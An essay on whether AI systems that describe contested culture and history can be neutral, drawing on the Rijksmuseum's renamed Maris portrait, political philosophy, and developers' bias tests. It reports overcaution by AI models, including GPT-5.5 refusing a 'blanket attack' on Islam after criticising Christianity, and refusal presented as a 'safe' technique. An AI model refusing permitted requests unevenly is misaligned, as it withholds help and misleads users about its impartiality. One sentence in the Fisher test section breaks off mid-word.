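# Neutrality and cultural humility as goals for AI systems that present contested culture and history

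## The question and where the two goals come from

Writers on AI have proposed neutrality and cultural humility as goals for systems that describe disputed culture and history. Neutrality means favouring no side of a dispute. Cultural humility, an idea from health care and library science, means examining one's own standpoint and working with the people one describes. The two goals can lead to different words for the same thing. One example is the history of a small portrait in the Rijksmuseum, the Dutch national museum in Amsterdam.

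Simon Maris painted the portrait around 1906. A Black girl sits in an armchair, richly dressed, with a fan in her right hand. The painting and its sister versions have gone by these names:

| Date | Name | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | Isabella (negress) | Maris, in a letter to an art dealer about a sketch |
| 1908 | Little Negress | A newspaper, reporting on an exhibition in The Hague (possibly of another version) |
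| 1916 | Portrait | The Stedelijk Museum, Amsterdam |
| 1922 | East Indian type; Oriental girl sitting in an armchair | The Rijksmuseum, on acquiring the painting |
| 1970s | Little Negress | A Rijksmuseum curator |
| 2015 | Young Woman with a Fan | The Rijksmuseum, after a public debate |
| 2020 | Isabella | The Rijksmuseum, after archive research |

The Rijksmuseum's *Terminology* page gives the museum's own account of the changes. The rest comes from Lambrechts (2020), *From Young Woman with a Fan to Isabella*. She went through the artist's family papers and found the sitter's name in two photograph captions, a note and the letter of 1907. She concluded that Maris had painted "an individual, not a type". She also called the 2015 title neutral, as the museum had on its label. The title was neutral about race but wrong about the sitter's age, since the photographs show a child of about twelve.

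Lambrechts treated the first name as certain, but the Rijksmuseum no longer does. Its catalogue entry, *Isabella*, now cautions that this was "possibly not her real name", because models often used aliases. The museum's *What is the true identity of the girl in this painting* adds that Maris may even have invented the name.

The obvious title for an AI system to use is "Isabella", which the artist chose. But a system that gives only that title leaves out why the museum changed it, and one that presents the 1970s title as a plain description repeats an insult. The museum keeps every old title on file, so a system could in principle draw on all of them.

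### Classifying, summarising and presenting

The question comes up when a system puts an item into a category. In *Pothen*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed nine AI models pictures of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, and asked for each object's title, culture, period, origin and maker. All five answers matched the museum's record for only 2.13% to 7.87% of objects. One model named the Union Porcelain Works, an American firm, as the maker of a dish but still labeled its culture European, apparently because of the dish's style.

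In *Polytropos*, the same group (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then compared free descriptions of 230 objects by curators and five models. The curators' text pointed to one particular object in 32.61% of cases, and the models' text did so in 7.83% to 13.04%. Something similar happened in 1922, when the Rijksmuseum recorded a type where Maris had painted a person. The comparison between curators and models is not quite equal, because curators write from the museum's files, while the models answered one standard prompt. All five models were also small or cheap ones from 2025, so stronger models may do better.

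Summarising raises the question again, because a summary leaves most things out. Someone who writes two sentences on Maris's portrait has to decide whether the renaming is the main point or a minor detail. *From Human-Centered AI to Culturally Situated AI* (2026) gives summarising the causes of a political conflict as an example of a task with no culturally neutral answer. The paper argues for this claim but does not test it, and the claim is more convincing for causes than it would be for dates.

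AI is also used for presentation, meaning what the visitor or reader finally gets. The Cleveland Museum of Art has used Google's Gemini model to describe most of a collection of more than 68,000 objects for blind and low-vision visitors. The museum's *Making Art Accessible to All* limits each description to what is visible, excludes outside context and discourages censoring offensive content. A description of Maris's portrait that followed these rules would avoid the dispute over the title, but it would still have to deal with the girl's colour. Under the National Gallery of Art's *Collection Image Descriptions*, human describers should describe skin colour and not race, do so for every person in a picture, and make exceptions sometimes, especially for black-and-white photographs. Even a rule of plain description therefore leaves someone with a contested choice. The Rijksmuseum faces the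 same choice, since it has been working with Microsoft on AI that generates audio descriptions of its art.

### Four kinds of dispute

This material is contested knowledge, meaning informed groups disagree about it. They can disagree about four different things, which are worth distinguishing because evidence settles only some of these disputes.

Disputes about the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki involve both facts and values. Estimates of the death toll range from roughly 100,000 to over 200,000. People also disagree about whether the bombings were justified, which is a question of values. When Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans, 35% said yes, 31% said no and a third were not sure. A more accurate death toll might narrow the factual dispute, but it would not by itself end the disagreement over whether the bombings were justified.

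Disputes over names can continue even when everyone agrees on the facts. The Museums Association (2016) reported that when the Rijksmuseum began changing the titles of its artworks, some people called it rewriting history in the name of political correctness, while others thought it sensible to update titles that artists had often not chosen. Martine Gosselink, then head of the museum's history department, told the press that the point was to avoid "names given by whites to others". According to The Independent, she compared the old titles to a foreign museum labelling Dutch people "cheeseheads".

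The last kind of dispute is over who has the authority to tell a story or show an object at all. US federal regulations (eCFR) require museums to get free, prior and informed consent before they exhibit the human remains or cultural items that the rules cover, even if the labels are accurate and politely worded. The consent must come from lineal descendants, Indian Tribes or Native Hawaiian organizations.

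Maris's portrait involves more than one of these questions. Whether the girl was called Isabella is a question of fact, and whether the old titles belong on the wall is a question of names. The question of authority is the hardest, because Lambrechts could not find a surname, and without one there is little chance of tracing relatives who could be asked.

### Where a system makes the choice

Most current AI systems learn from examples, called training data. A language model learns from large amounts of text, and a vision-language model from images paired with text. This text may include old catalogues. According to the Rijksmuseum Bulletin, descriptions of a large part of the museum's collection still come straight from old inventory books. Old titles can also remain in copies of a record after the museum changes them. On Europeana, which gathers records from European museums, the record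 *Young Woman with a Fan* (2018) still has the 2015 title and a text that lists four earlier ones. English-language newspapers added their own translations. A model's training data could easily contain the superseded names more often than the current one. The model's own descriptions may then be used to train the next model, since such descriptions already enter catalogues, search results and training data, as Jiang and colleagues point out.

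Developers often have people, called annotators, label the examples with short tags such as "portrait" or "girl" that the system learns to predict. Huang and Liem (2022), in *Social Inclusion in Curated Contexts*, note that annotators are often low-paid members of minority communities, and that the task normally calls for a standard description rather than their own view of the picture. The list of permitted labels matters as much as the person choosing from it. ImageNet, a very large set of labelled pictures, included offensive categories for people, which were removed from the public version after critics drew attention to them.

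Ranking determines which items a person sees first, or at all. The Rijksmuseum has 800,000 works online, and its director cited the difficulty of searching them as a reason for its AI search tool (The Art Newspaper, 2024). Harvard Art Museums have more than 53 million machine-made tags and descriptions for searching almost 380,000 images. The Metropolitan Museum treats AI descriptions as input for search and does not yet show them to visitors, according to a talk listed by MCN (2026), a museum technology conference. Visitors therefore cannot see when a bad description keeps an object out of their results or returns it for the wrong query.

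Developers also write instructions that the model receives before any user's request. Norway's National Museum designs its prompts "to produce neutral, descriptive text", according to its *Responsible use of AI in the collection*, and lets staff edit the output. The final answer also depends on the user's request and any records that the developer supplies with it.

An instruction to be neutral does not guarantee a neutral answer. In *Seeing History Unseen*, Mähr and Twente told four models to describe historical images from Basel in neutral, precise and fact-based language, and gave them the catalogue data for each image. One image was an antisemitic caricature from 1898. The description that scholars ranked best identified the caricature as antisemitic, but then described one figure as a "rich Jew", as if this were simply what the drawing showed. Mähr and Twente trace the phrase to the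 catalogue data or to the model's training. The scholars ranked descriptions of only 20 images, and Mähr and Twente chose this one for close reading, so the case is little evidence of how often this happens. It does show that a model can repeat old wording despite an explicit instruction, and that expert readers who are judging mainly for concision and style can still rank the result best.

### Huang and Liem's proposal

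Han-Yin Huang and Cynthia Liem, both at Delft University of Technology, contrast the two goals for AI in a paper for a 2022 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Jo and Gebru's *Lessons from Archives* (2020) had already proposed archives as a model for collecting data. Huang and Liem extend the comparison to the steps after collection. A museum collects objects, interprets them and presents a selection to the public. AI developers collect data, have people and algorithms interpret it, and present a selection as search results or recommendations. In both cases somebody decides what counts as relevant, and most of the audience never sees what was left out.

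Huang and Liem's first principle is that practitioners should stop claiming neutrality and practise cultural humility. Museums write a collection policy, choose by it and revise it, rather than trying to collect an unbiased sample of the world. Huang and Liem want dataset makers to document their choices in a similar way. They argue that people who claim or strive to be neutral lose the chance to deal with their own biases. That seems too strong, because a team can aim at neutrality and still look for its own biases, and the paper does not compare teams that aim at neutrality with teams that don't. *Equity Bias* (2026) goes further, arguing that removing bias from AI is impossible and therefore not the ethical task.

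The second principle is to suit the interpretation to the situation. An exhibition in New York hung a painting of a carriage driver in Central Park beside two texts, one by the curator and one by a working carriage driver. Everybody saw the same painting and could read both texts, whereas recommender systems usually personalise by giving different people different items. Huang and Liem apply the idea to Maris's portrait, which one person may describe as a seated girl with a fan, another as an oil on canvas, and a third as the work that set off the museum's renaming. They conclude that nobody should look for a single "neutral" description. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), a study with citizens and professionals in Latin America, argues that knowing more about each culture would not remove the need for judgement, since even a system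 with "cultural omniscience" could not fit its answers to every individual. The study calls perfect neutrality unattainable but still includes neutrality among the strategies worth trying.

Community participation is the third principle. A museum in Rotterdam registered a Bulgarian man's minivan as heritage but let him keep using it, because he still needed it to carry passengers between Bulgaria and the Netherlands. A committee of residents now decides what else to add to the collection. Huang and Liem contrast this with data labelling, where people from minority communities work on a question that somebody else set. *Beyond Bias* (2026), which grew out of workshops on generative AI, describes a larger role for communities that could include choosing the data, adjusting the model, writing the prompts and taking part in governance.

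Huang and Liem base this entire argument on museum practice. They test no AI system, and they describe museum projects without measuring what those projects achieved. They also concede that museums have not solved the problem. In 2020, the British Museum published a statement of solidarity with Black Lives Matter, and critics responded by pointing to the colonial-era objects in its collection.

Huang and Liem identify one real policy on which the two goals conflict. The National Library of the Netherlands includes neutrality among its principles for using AI and explains it as "not steering users into directions that they may not choose" without AI. Yet Dutch libraries also worry that recommender systems will narrow what people read, and the 2015 law that governs public libraries lists pluriformity, a range of different views, among their core values but does not mention neutrality. Huang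 and Liem side with the law and suggest that a library's recommender perhaps ought to steer readers towards perspectives they would not have chosen for themselves.

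## What neutrality means, and whether it is possible

The Dutch national library and Norway's National Museum both want AI to be neutral. The library means that AI should not steer readers, while the museum means that it should use plain wording, so a system could meet either demand and fail the other.

Political philosophers have distinguished the meanings of neutrality in the most detail. They ask whether a government can avoid taking sides between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Most of their distinctions also apply to an AI system that describes the past, though some need adjusting.

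### Aim, procedure and effect

The philosopher John Rawls separated three senses of neutrality in *Political Liberalism* (1993). A policy has neutrality of aim if its makers did not design it to favour one outlook over another. Rudisill explains in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill* that a procedure is neutral if people justify it without appealing to any values, or by appealing only to values shared by everyone affected. A policy has neutrality of effect if it leaves no outlook stronger or weaker than before.

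Rawls wanted neutrality of aim but abandoned neutrality of effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), he thought it futile to try to cancel out the influence of institutions such as schools on what people come to believe. Rudisill considers Rawls's theory procedurally neutral as well, while others think it is neutral only in aim.

An AI system can more easily use a more concrete version of neutral procedure, which is to apply the same rule to every side regardless of the result. This is close to what the political theorist Alan Patten calls neutrality of treatment in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). In one of his examples, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Softball and cricket players have the same right to book it, but the town has too few cricketers for a game. The authority has treated both groups alike, but only the softball players are much better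 off.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz set a stricter test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Iwasa (2010) quotes it at length in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*. Raz's main definition, which combines aim and effect, counts people as neutral only if they help or hinder both parties equally, and do so because the effect is equal. If they treat both parties equally for some other reason, Raz calls the result by-product neutrality.

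Raz also asked how much a neutral party has to keep equal. Narrow neutrality covers only what the parties want because of their conflict, such as weapons. Comprehensive neutrality covers everything relevant to the conflict, including food. When an AI system summarises a dispute, narrow neutrality might cover the disputed claims and names, while comprehensive neutrality would also cover the pictures, paragraph order and anything else that could sway a reader.

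### One archive, three summaries

Suppose a colonial archive holds 100 documents about a revolt. Officials wrote 90, which blame outside agitators, and colonised people wrote the other 10, which blame a new tax. An AI system has to summarise the archive, and its developers consider three rules for dividing the summary between the two explanations.

| Rule | Officials / colonised | Who could object |
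|---|---|---|
| Count every document equally | 90/10 | The colonised, who had less chance to write records or to have them kept |
| Treat the two parties equally | 50/50 | Anyone who wants documents to count equally, since each petition now gets nine times the space of an official letter |
| Leave readers' opinions where they were | Depends on the readers | Anyone who hoped to learn something |

The first two rules are both neutral procedures, because each treats all its units alike. They use different units, and the idea of a neutral procedure does not determine which unit to use. Counting independent accounts, for example, gives 75/25 if 60 of the official documents repeat one of the other 30. *What is Neutrality?* (2014), an article in legal theory, makes a similar point about religion and culture in public life. It argues that one interpretation of neutrality, which keeps religious and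 cultural expression out of the public sphere, has crowded out two others, proportional and compensatory neutrality. The 90/10 summary resembles proportional neutrality, and the 50/50 summary is closer to compensatory neutrality.

A summary of a colonial revolt that gives both sides equal space may still not give the colonised an equal hearing. Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, reports an argument by the philosopher Will Kymlicka that dominant groups set the terms in which a society discusses what is valuable, so other groups can speak and still not be understood. People who petitioned a colonial office, for example, may have had to use the office's own vocabulary. A summary that gave half its space to their words could then still describe the revolt in official terms.

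The third rule has no fixed answer because the balance it requires depends on what the reader already believes. For example, readers' opinions could be scored from 0 to 100, where 100 means full belief in the officials' account. If a summary moves each reader halfway towards its own balance, a reader who starts at 80 stays there only if the officials get 80% of the space, and a reader who starts at 30 stays there only if they get 30%. If both read a summary that gives the officials 55%, they end at 67.5 and 42.5. Their average is still 55 but both have moved, so a summary can be neutral in its effect on an audience as a whole without being neutral in its effect on anyone in it.

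The rule also depends on a baseline, the situation against which one measures the change. The baseline could be readers' present opinions. But if those opinions come from schoolbooks based on the official records, the colonised could reasonably ask for a different baseline, such as what readers would believe if both sides had left equal records. Raz held that there are always several baselines and no rational grounds for preferring one.

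A developer could choose any of the three rules without wanting to favour anyone, so neutrality of aim does not help the developer choose between the three summaries.

The system cannot work out what happened from any of these rules. If the officials report 40 deaths and a petition names 212 people who died, the right figure depends on the evidence, and no evidence supports the midpoint, 126. An accurate summary can also fail to be neutral, for example by describing every burnt government office and never mentioning the tax. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example, in which someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the system replies with the current share. The figure may be right, but the reader may take it as an endorsement.

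Objectivity concerns how people handle evidence, including evidence against what they already believe. An objective historian can read all 100 documents and conclude that the tax caused the revolt. She is then no longer neutral about the cause, but she has done nothing wrong. Equal airtime is the 50/50 rule. On questions of fact, it becomes false balance when one account has much better evidence than the other.

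### The argument that no output is neutral

Several writers have argued that neutrality is impossible. Applied to an AI system, their points can form a single argument:

1. Every description selects.
2. Selection follows some standard of relevance.
3. No standard is common to all sides.
4. Declining to answer also helps someone.
5. Therefore no output is neutral.

The first premise, that every account selects, is plainly true of summaries. Word choice is also a form of selection, since "revolt", "disturbance" and "uprising" can refer to the same events but invite different judgements. *Neutrality*, a paper on propaganda and the theory of meaning, goes further and rejects the idea that language has a neutral core. But selecting is not the same as favouring a side. If both sides agree that the revolt began in March, a system that gives the month and leaves out the weather has not obviously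 helped either of them.

The second premise also holds up well. Even a lottery follows a standard, that every document should have the same chance of being chosen. It can also produce lopsided results. If a system draws five of the 100 documents at random, there is a 58% chance that none is by the colonised.

The third premise is the most disputed. Rawls hoped that people with very different outlooks could still agree on some political values, and that neutrality could rest on these. Rudisill tests this against what John Stuart Mill called the "Calvinistic theory", which holds that all human good consists in obedience. Someone who believes this sees no reason why a state should accommodate people who disagree. Rawls knew about such cases and was content to leave them out, but then not all sides share his standard. The Law and Religion Forum's *The Dis-integration of Neutrality* (2012) describes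 the same difficulty in disputes over religious freedom. Religions disagree about whether governments should be neutral, so a government that endorses neutrality takes a position in that disagreement. Iwasa argues more generally that any case for neutral politics relies on some contested idea of what politics is for.

Patten replies persuasively that people can have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to keep Sweden's friendship. That reason is not neutral in any deep sense, but the United States can still be neutral between Denmark and Norway. Similarly, a museum might want an even-handed summary of the revolt because it values readers' independence. People who do not value that independence can object to the policy, but their objection does not show that the summary favours the officials or the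 colonised.

There is also some evidence that people who disagree about an issue can agree on what makes a good answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive political issues. On every issue, at least one answer won high approval from both sides. When an answer gave each side one short paragraph, the two sides' approval differed by less than 5% on average. This counts against the third premise if the premise means that opponents never accept the same answer, but it does not show that opponents everywhere would. The participants all lived in one country, and the researchers chose issues that depend on values rather than facts. In the archive, the two sides also disagree about facts, and some people may not accept that the other side is entitled to tell the story.

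Declining to answer raises a separate problem, which the philosopher Alan Montefiore illustrated with a family quarrel. Two children each ask their father for support, and he knows that if he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win. Fisher and colleagues cite Iwasa for the claim that inaction favours the stronger side, and conclude that nobody can be neutral by doing nothing. But Iwasa, following Raz, argues that the father may well be neutral when he stays out, even though he is being unfair to the younger child. On this reading, the example does not show that declining to answer is partial.

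Raz's own example is better support for the fourth premise. Uruguay had no commercial or other relations with Somalia or Ethiopia when they went to war. It might have been able to supply a commodity that was useful to both but scarce in only one. If withholding the commodity counts as hindering the country that lacks it, Uruguay has to start supplying that country to be neutral. But as neutrality is ordinarily understood, a country breaks it by starting to supply one side with militarily useful goods in the middle of a war. Helping and not helping can therefore each count as neutral or as non-neutral.

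Wojciech Sadurski, a legal philosopher, answered that the warring countries had made their plans with some idea of who would supply them. If neither expected supplies from Uruguay, then Uruguay hindered neither by not sending any. Iwasa objects that expectations can differ even in the same circumstances. They can, but Sadurski's test still seems useful for some AI systems. If a general assistant answers questions about every revolt but one, its users expect an answer about that one too, and a refusal leaves them with whatever they read in their schoolbooks. Users would not expect such an answer from a museum tool that only describes what is visible in a picture.

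Fisher and colleagues add the technical premise that bias can enter a model through its training data, and again when developers adjust it using human ratings of its answers, often without anyone intending it. A model's answers also vary from one occasion to the next, so, like the lottery over documents, it might be neutral on average and still give a particular user a slanted answer.

These are good reasons to expect slanted answers, but they do not prove that every answer is slanted. Fisher and colleagues call the complete removal of bias "an unsolved research challenge", which is weaker than calling it impossible. A model trained mostly on official records can still give both parties the same amount of space, and anyone can check this by counting the words. They also argue that nobody can fully establish the consequences of an answer or the intentions behind it, but an answer can be neutral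 even if nobody can confirm it.

### Which senses survive

The argument that neutrality is impossible goes wrong when the word "neutral" changes meaning between the premises and the conclusion. Silence may help one side, and so may not be neutral in its effects. If opponents share no standard, it is hard to justify a response on neutral grounds. Neither point shows that a developer meant to favour anyone or applied different rules to different sides.

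Neutrality of effect is the least defensible kind. A system could achieve it by luck, or when it has a single reader whose opinions are known. With a large and mixed audience, a system that conveys anything new will almost certainly move some readers towards one side. Patten adds that almost no policy passes this test. Even basic liberties disadvantage unpopular outlooks, which would keep more followers if the law stopped people from leaving them. The test is especially odd for summaries, because a summary that teaches readers a relevant fact may change their minds and would then count as non-neutral.

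Neutrality of aim is still possible, but it is too easy to achieve. Patten imagines legislators who have no view on whether a religion is true but give it official status because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. Their aim and justification are both neutral, yet most people would call an established church a clear departure from neutrality. Developers who count documents because it is easy are in much the same position.

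Aims are also hard to observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives this as one reason some neutralists look instead at the reasons officials give in public. Aims are slightly easier to observe with AI, because a developer can publish the instructions a model receives. But those instructions are evidence of what the developer wanted, not of what the model does, as the description of the antisemitic caricature from Basel showed.

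Neutrality of justification, which is closest to Rawls's procedural sense, partly survives. It requires reasons that do not depend on one side's contested values. Lowry follows the philosopher Michael Pendlebury in arguing that unequal effects can weaken such reasons. One of his examples is a government that promotes a common national culture to build support for equality. The government need not claim that the majority's culture is better, but minorities bear most of the burden, so they can reasonably find the justification weaker than the majority does. Lowry concludes that the policy has to come with minority rights.

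The 90/10 summary is open to a similar complaint. A developer can say that every document counts once, which seems to favour nobody. Descendants of the colonised can answer that the colonial government decided which documents were written and kept. The rule is still coherent, but it now needs a further defence or some compensating measure, such as an opening sentence about who made the records.

Neutrality of procedure in the simpler sense also survives, once somebody has chosen the units. Patten describes three ways for a state to treat outlooks alike, and each has a rough equivalent for the archive:

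- The state can stay out of the matter and apply only general rules. A system could list all 100 documents by date and summarise none of them.
- It can provide things that almost everyone uses, such as a fire service. A system could give the places, the dates and the author of each document.
- It can support each outlook separately and to a similar extent. A system could write one account from the official documents and another from the petitions.

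All three are possible, and outsiders could check whether a system had followed its rule, though they would still have to argue about whether it was the right rule.

### Getting closer to neutrality

Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality is impossible but propose eight techniques developers can use to approximate it. They quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", while Iwasa reads Raz as arguing that a state cannot even approximate neutrality. These readings may conflict less than they seem to. Once the parties and the baseline are fixed, one action can clearly come closer than another to helping both sides equally. Raz's doubts, in a section titled "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality", concern a state that deals with whole ways of life. A summary of one revolt is much narrower, so degrees of neutrality make more sense there.

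A summary can become more neutral in one sense while becoming less neutral in another. Suppose the document rule gives officials 90 per cent of the summary and the party rule gives them 50 per cent. For any share between 50 and 90 per cent, the distances from the two rules add up to 40 points. A 70/30 compromise is therefore no more neutral overall than 90/10 or 50/50, unless somebody first decides that one rule matters more.

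A developer can rule out some summaries as biased even if no summary can be fully neutral. A summary that gives the colonised no space is 10 points from the document rule and 50 from the party rule. It does worse than the 90/10 summary on both, so a developer can reject it without knowing which rule is better.

How much the two rules conflict depends on the archive. If it holds 52 official documents and 48 by the colonised, they differ by only two percentage points. Dai and Xiao describe something similar in research on fair prediction, where three common measures of fairness cannot all hold unless the predictions are perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Yet when researchers allowed small departures from each measure and tested this on 18 real datasets, the conflict was often smaller in practice than the theory implied. Dai and Xiao therefore recommend that developers keep conflicting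 measures instead of picking one. That is sensible advice for the archive too, but small departures will not reconcile a 90/10 split with a 50/50 split.

Neutrality is harder with more parties. Iwasa imagines two people who want different amounts of some good, −4 and 6. A supply of 1 is equally far from both. Then a third person arrives who wants exactly 1, and no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa adds that the state could approximate neutrality by supplying 1,000, which nobody wants. This is true only if we compare the distances by their ratios. The difference between the largest and smallest distances is 10 at a supply of 1,000 (where the distances are 1,004, 994 and 999), but only 5 at a supply of 1 (where they are 5, 5 and 0).

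The example does show that equal treatment can be equally useless to everyone, as a blanket refusal to discuss the revolt would be. Stray and colleagues' standard, maximum equal approval, avoids this by first excluding any answer if another would please one group more without pleasing any other group less. It then picks the remaining answer with the most equal approval across groups. This standard is workable, but it measures what people think of an answer, so an answer could satisfy both sides and still move readers towards one of them, or get the number of deaths wrong.

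Developers also have to decide how binding neutrality should be. Lowry distinguishes strict neutrality, which allows no departures, from Pendlebury's moderate version, under which people who want a departure have to justify it. The moderate version suits the archive better, because any division of the space departs from neutrality in some sense. A developer who chooses 50/50 could point out that the colonial government controlled the records, while one who chooses 90/10 would have to explain why that control does not matter.

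## How AI systems are built and tested for neutrality

Wikipedia's volunteer editors were applying a neutrality policy, called the neutral point of view, long before anyone wrote one for chatbots. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) condenses it into eight requirements. An article should present all significant views fairly and in proportion, and take no side. It should use factual, unpersuasive language, avoid judgemental words and keep an even tone. It should also separate facts from opinions, never state a seriously contested claim as a fact, and avoid exaggerating fringe views.

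Wikipedia's rule of due weight gives each view space according to its support in reliable published sources. This provides an answer to the question of what to count, which the colonial archive raised. An editor writing about the revolt would mainly count historians' accounts, not the 100 documents or the two parties. Suppose 20 historians have written about it, and 14 blame the tax, 5 blame outside agitators and 1 blames a foreign plot. The tax would get most of the space and the agitators less. The plot is a fringe view, so it might get a clause or nothing. Editors also attribute opinions to the people who hold them. They could report that the governor called the petitioners ungrateful, but they could not describe the petitioners that way in the article's own voice.

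Giving views due weight reproduces any bias in the sources. According to earlier research cited by Vlahos and colleagues, bias in Wikipedia comes partly from its editors, who are mostly Western, young, white and male, and partly from sources written by similar people. If most historians of the revolt had read only the officials' papers, an article could follow the due weight policy fully and still favour the officials.

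Wikipedia's editors decide article by article which views are too marginal to include, and they can argue about it for months. An AI system cannot simply copy this procedure because, as Stray and colleagues point out, it has to make the same decision for any question a user types. They suggest that one way to automate the decision is to count people instead of sources. If an answer has room for k positions and the population has n members, any group of at least n/k people with similar enough views gets a position in the answer. With 1,000 people and room for four positions, a group needs at least 250 people.

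The two rules can give different answers. If 300 of the 1,000 people believed in the foreign plot, one rule would include that view in the answer even though only one historian in 20 supports it. Due weight seems the better rule for questions of fact, but it is less clear why historians should decide questions of value, such as whether the country should celebrate the revolt.

### Eight techniques

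Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques for approximating neutrality at three levels: a single answer, one system's overall behaviour, and all the systems that people use. The table applies each technique to the question of what caused the revolt and lists the main benefits and drawbacks that Fisher and colleagues give.

| Level | Technique | What the system does | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
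| Answer | Refusal | Declines to say | Safe and easy to understand | Frustrates users and can withhold information they need |
| Answer | Avoidance | Gives the date and place instead | More useful than a refusal | Can confuse users or hint at a view |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Sets out all the reasonable explanations | Broad and fair | Long, and can create false balance |
| Answer | Output transparency | Blames agitators, and adds that this answer favours the officials | Users can see the slant | The slant can still do harm |
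| System | Uniform neutrality | Gives the same answer in the former colony and in the country that ruled it | Consistent | Too generic for some requests |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Matches the user's own view | Fits what the user wants | Reinforces what the user already believes |
| System | System transparency | Comes with a published account of its biases | Users can choose a system that suits them | Biased answers can sway even users who know about the bias |
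| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Gives one answer while rival systems give others | Choice and competition | Contradictory answers, and room for unsafe systems |

Fisher and colleagues also rate the techniques on five qualities: utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, which means the user's control over what they see. No technique has all five, though uniform neutrality lacks only user agency. Refusal, avoidance and uniform neutrality are rated safe but limit the user's control, while the other five give users control but are not rated safe. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Setting out several explanations of an old tax revolt seems to carry little danger, so pluralism may be less risky for a museum than for a chatbot that discusses current politics.

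Developers still have to decide which technique fits which question. They can write a decision tree, which is easy to inspect but rigid. A tree works well for "Where can I vote?" but may not work for "Is climate change caused by human activity?", because people would disagree on the answers to the questions within the tree. Alternatively, developers can train the system on the responses that users prefer. This works better for unusual questions but may favour what the majority likes.

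To make AI systems more transparent, Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label". It would break down a model's leanings by type, list likely sources of bias, such as the training data and the people who rated the model's answers, and vary by country and language. Huang and Liem want dataset makers to provide something similar for the sake of cultural humility, so neutrality and cultural humility lead to much the same advice on this point.

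Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques four models were using in early 2025, with US-centred prompts. They thought political opin
prompts called for several views or a biased answer labelled as such, and that 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights called for a direct answer. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of the rights prompts directly, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed several views for 68.8% and avoided the question in another 16.7%. An even-handed list of views can be the wrong response to such prompts, since the Declaration includes principles such as the ban on slavery.

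The test was rough. GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, which came closest to the target. Two people checked 15 answers from each set of prompts, with an agreement rate of 75%. The label "biased" covered answers that took a side without saying so, which are hard to tell apart from direct answers when the question is about a basic right. All four models are also long out of date. Later tests mostly compare how well a model treats each side instead of identifying which technique it uses.

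### Developers' rules and paired prompts

In *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), Anthropic says it currently trains its Claude models to treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". The principle comes from *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic treats as the final authority on how it wants the models to behave. In a more detailed list, Anthropic says that Claude should not volunteer political opinions and should represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude should also be able to make the best case for most viewpoints in terms their supporters would recognise, and should prefer neutral to politically loaded terminology "where possible".

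OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states a broader aim, that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction and should be objective by default "with the user in control". The detailed rules are in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. One rule is that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI concedes that people could interpret this rule in many ways. When it compared the public's rankings of answers with those of a model applying the Spec, the two agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around the limits of acceptable speech.

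Anthropic's rule is close to neutrality of procedure, and it is fairly easy to test because developers can compare two answers. In a paired-prompt test, a developer gives the model mirror-image tasks from opposing sides and compares the results. Anthropic's version has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. eWeek's *Anthropic*, a news report, describes a pair in which the model has to argue in one answer that the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, strengthens healthcare, and in the other that it weakens it. A model that writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other does badly. The test also measures how well the model acknowledges opposing perspectives and how often it refuses.

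Anthropic reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These high scores depend on the grader, which is also an AI model. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do the task. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Anthropic acknowledged there is no agreed definition of political bias or consensus on how to measure it.

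Paired prompts also don't test how a system responds when a user doesn't ask for an argument. A system might get full marks for writing equally good essays blaming the tax and blaming outside agitators, but still blame the agitators whenever a user asks what caused the revolt.

OpenAI tests for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. MediaPost reports that when bias appeared, it usually took the form of personal opinion, uneven coverage or emotional escalation, and that unjustified refusals and dismissals of the user's view were rare.

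Researchers outside these companies have also used paired prompts, with much less favourable results. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, asked models to praise and criticise matched subjects such as capitalism and socialism. In one example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter critique of particular laws, movements and interpretations.

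Phan and colleagues score tone and helpfulness separately because a model can do well on one at the expense of the other. It can keep an even tone by hedging everything, which helps nobody, or it can be helpful by adopting whatever slant the prompt invites, which makes it manipulative whichever side the prompt favors. Of the leading models they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast did best, scoring 47.4% for tone and 87.6% for helpfulness.

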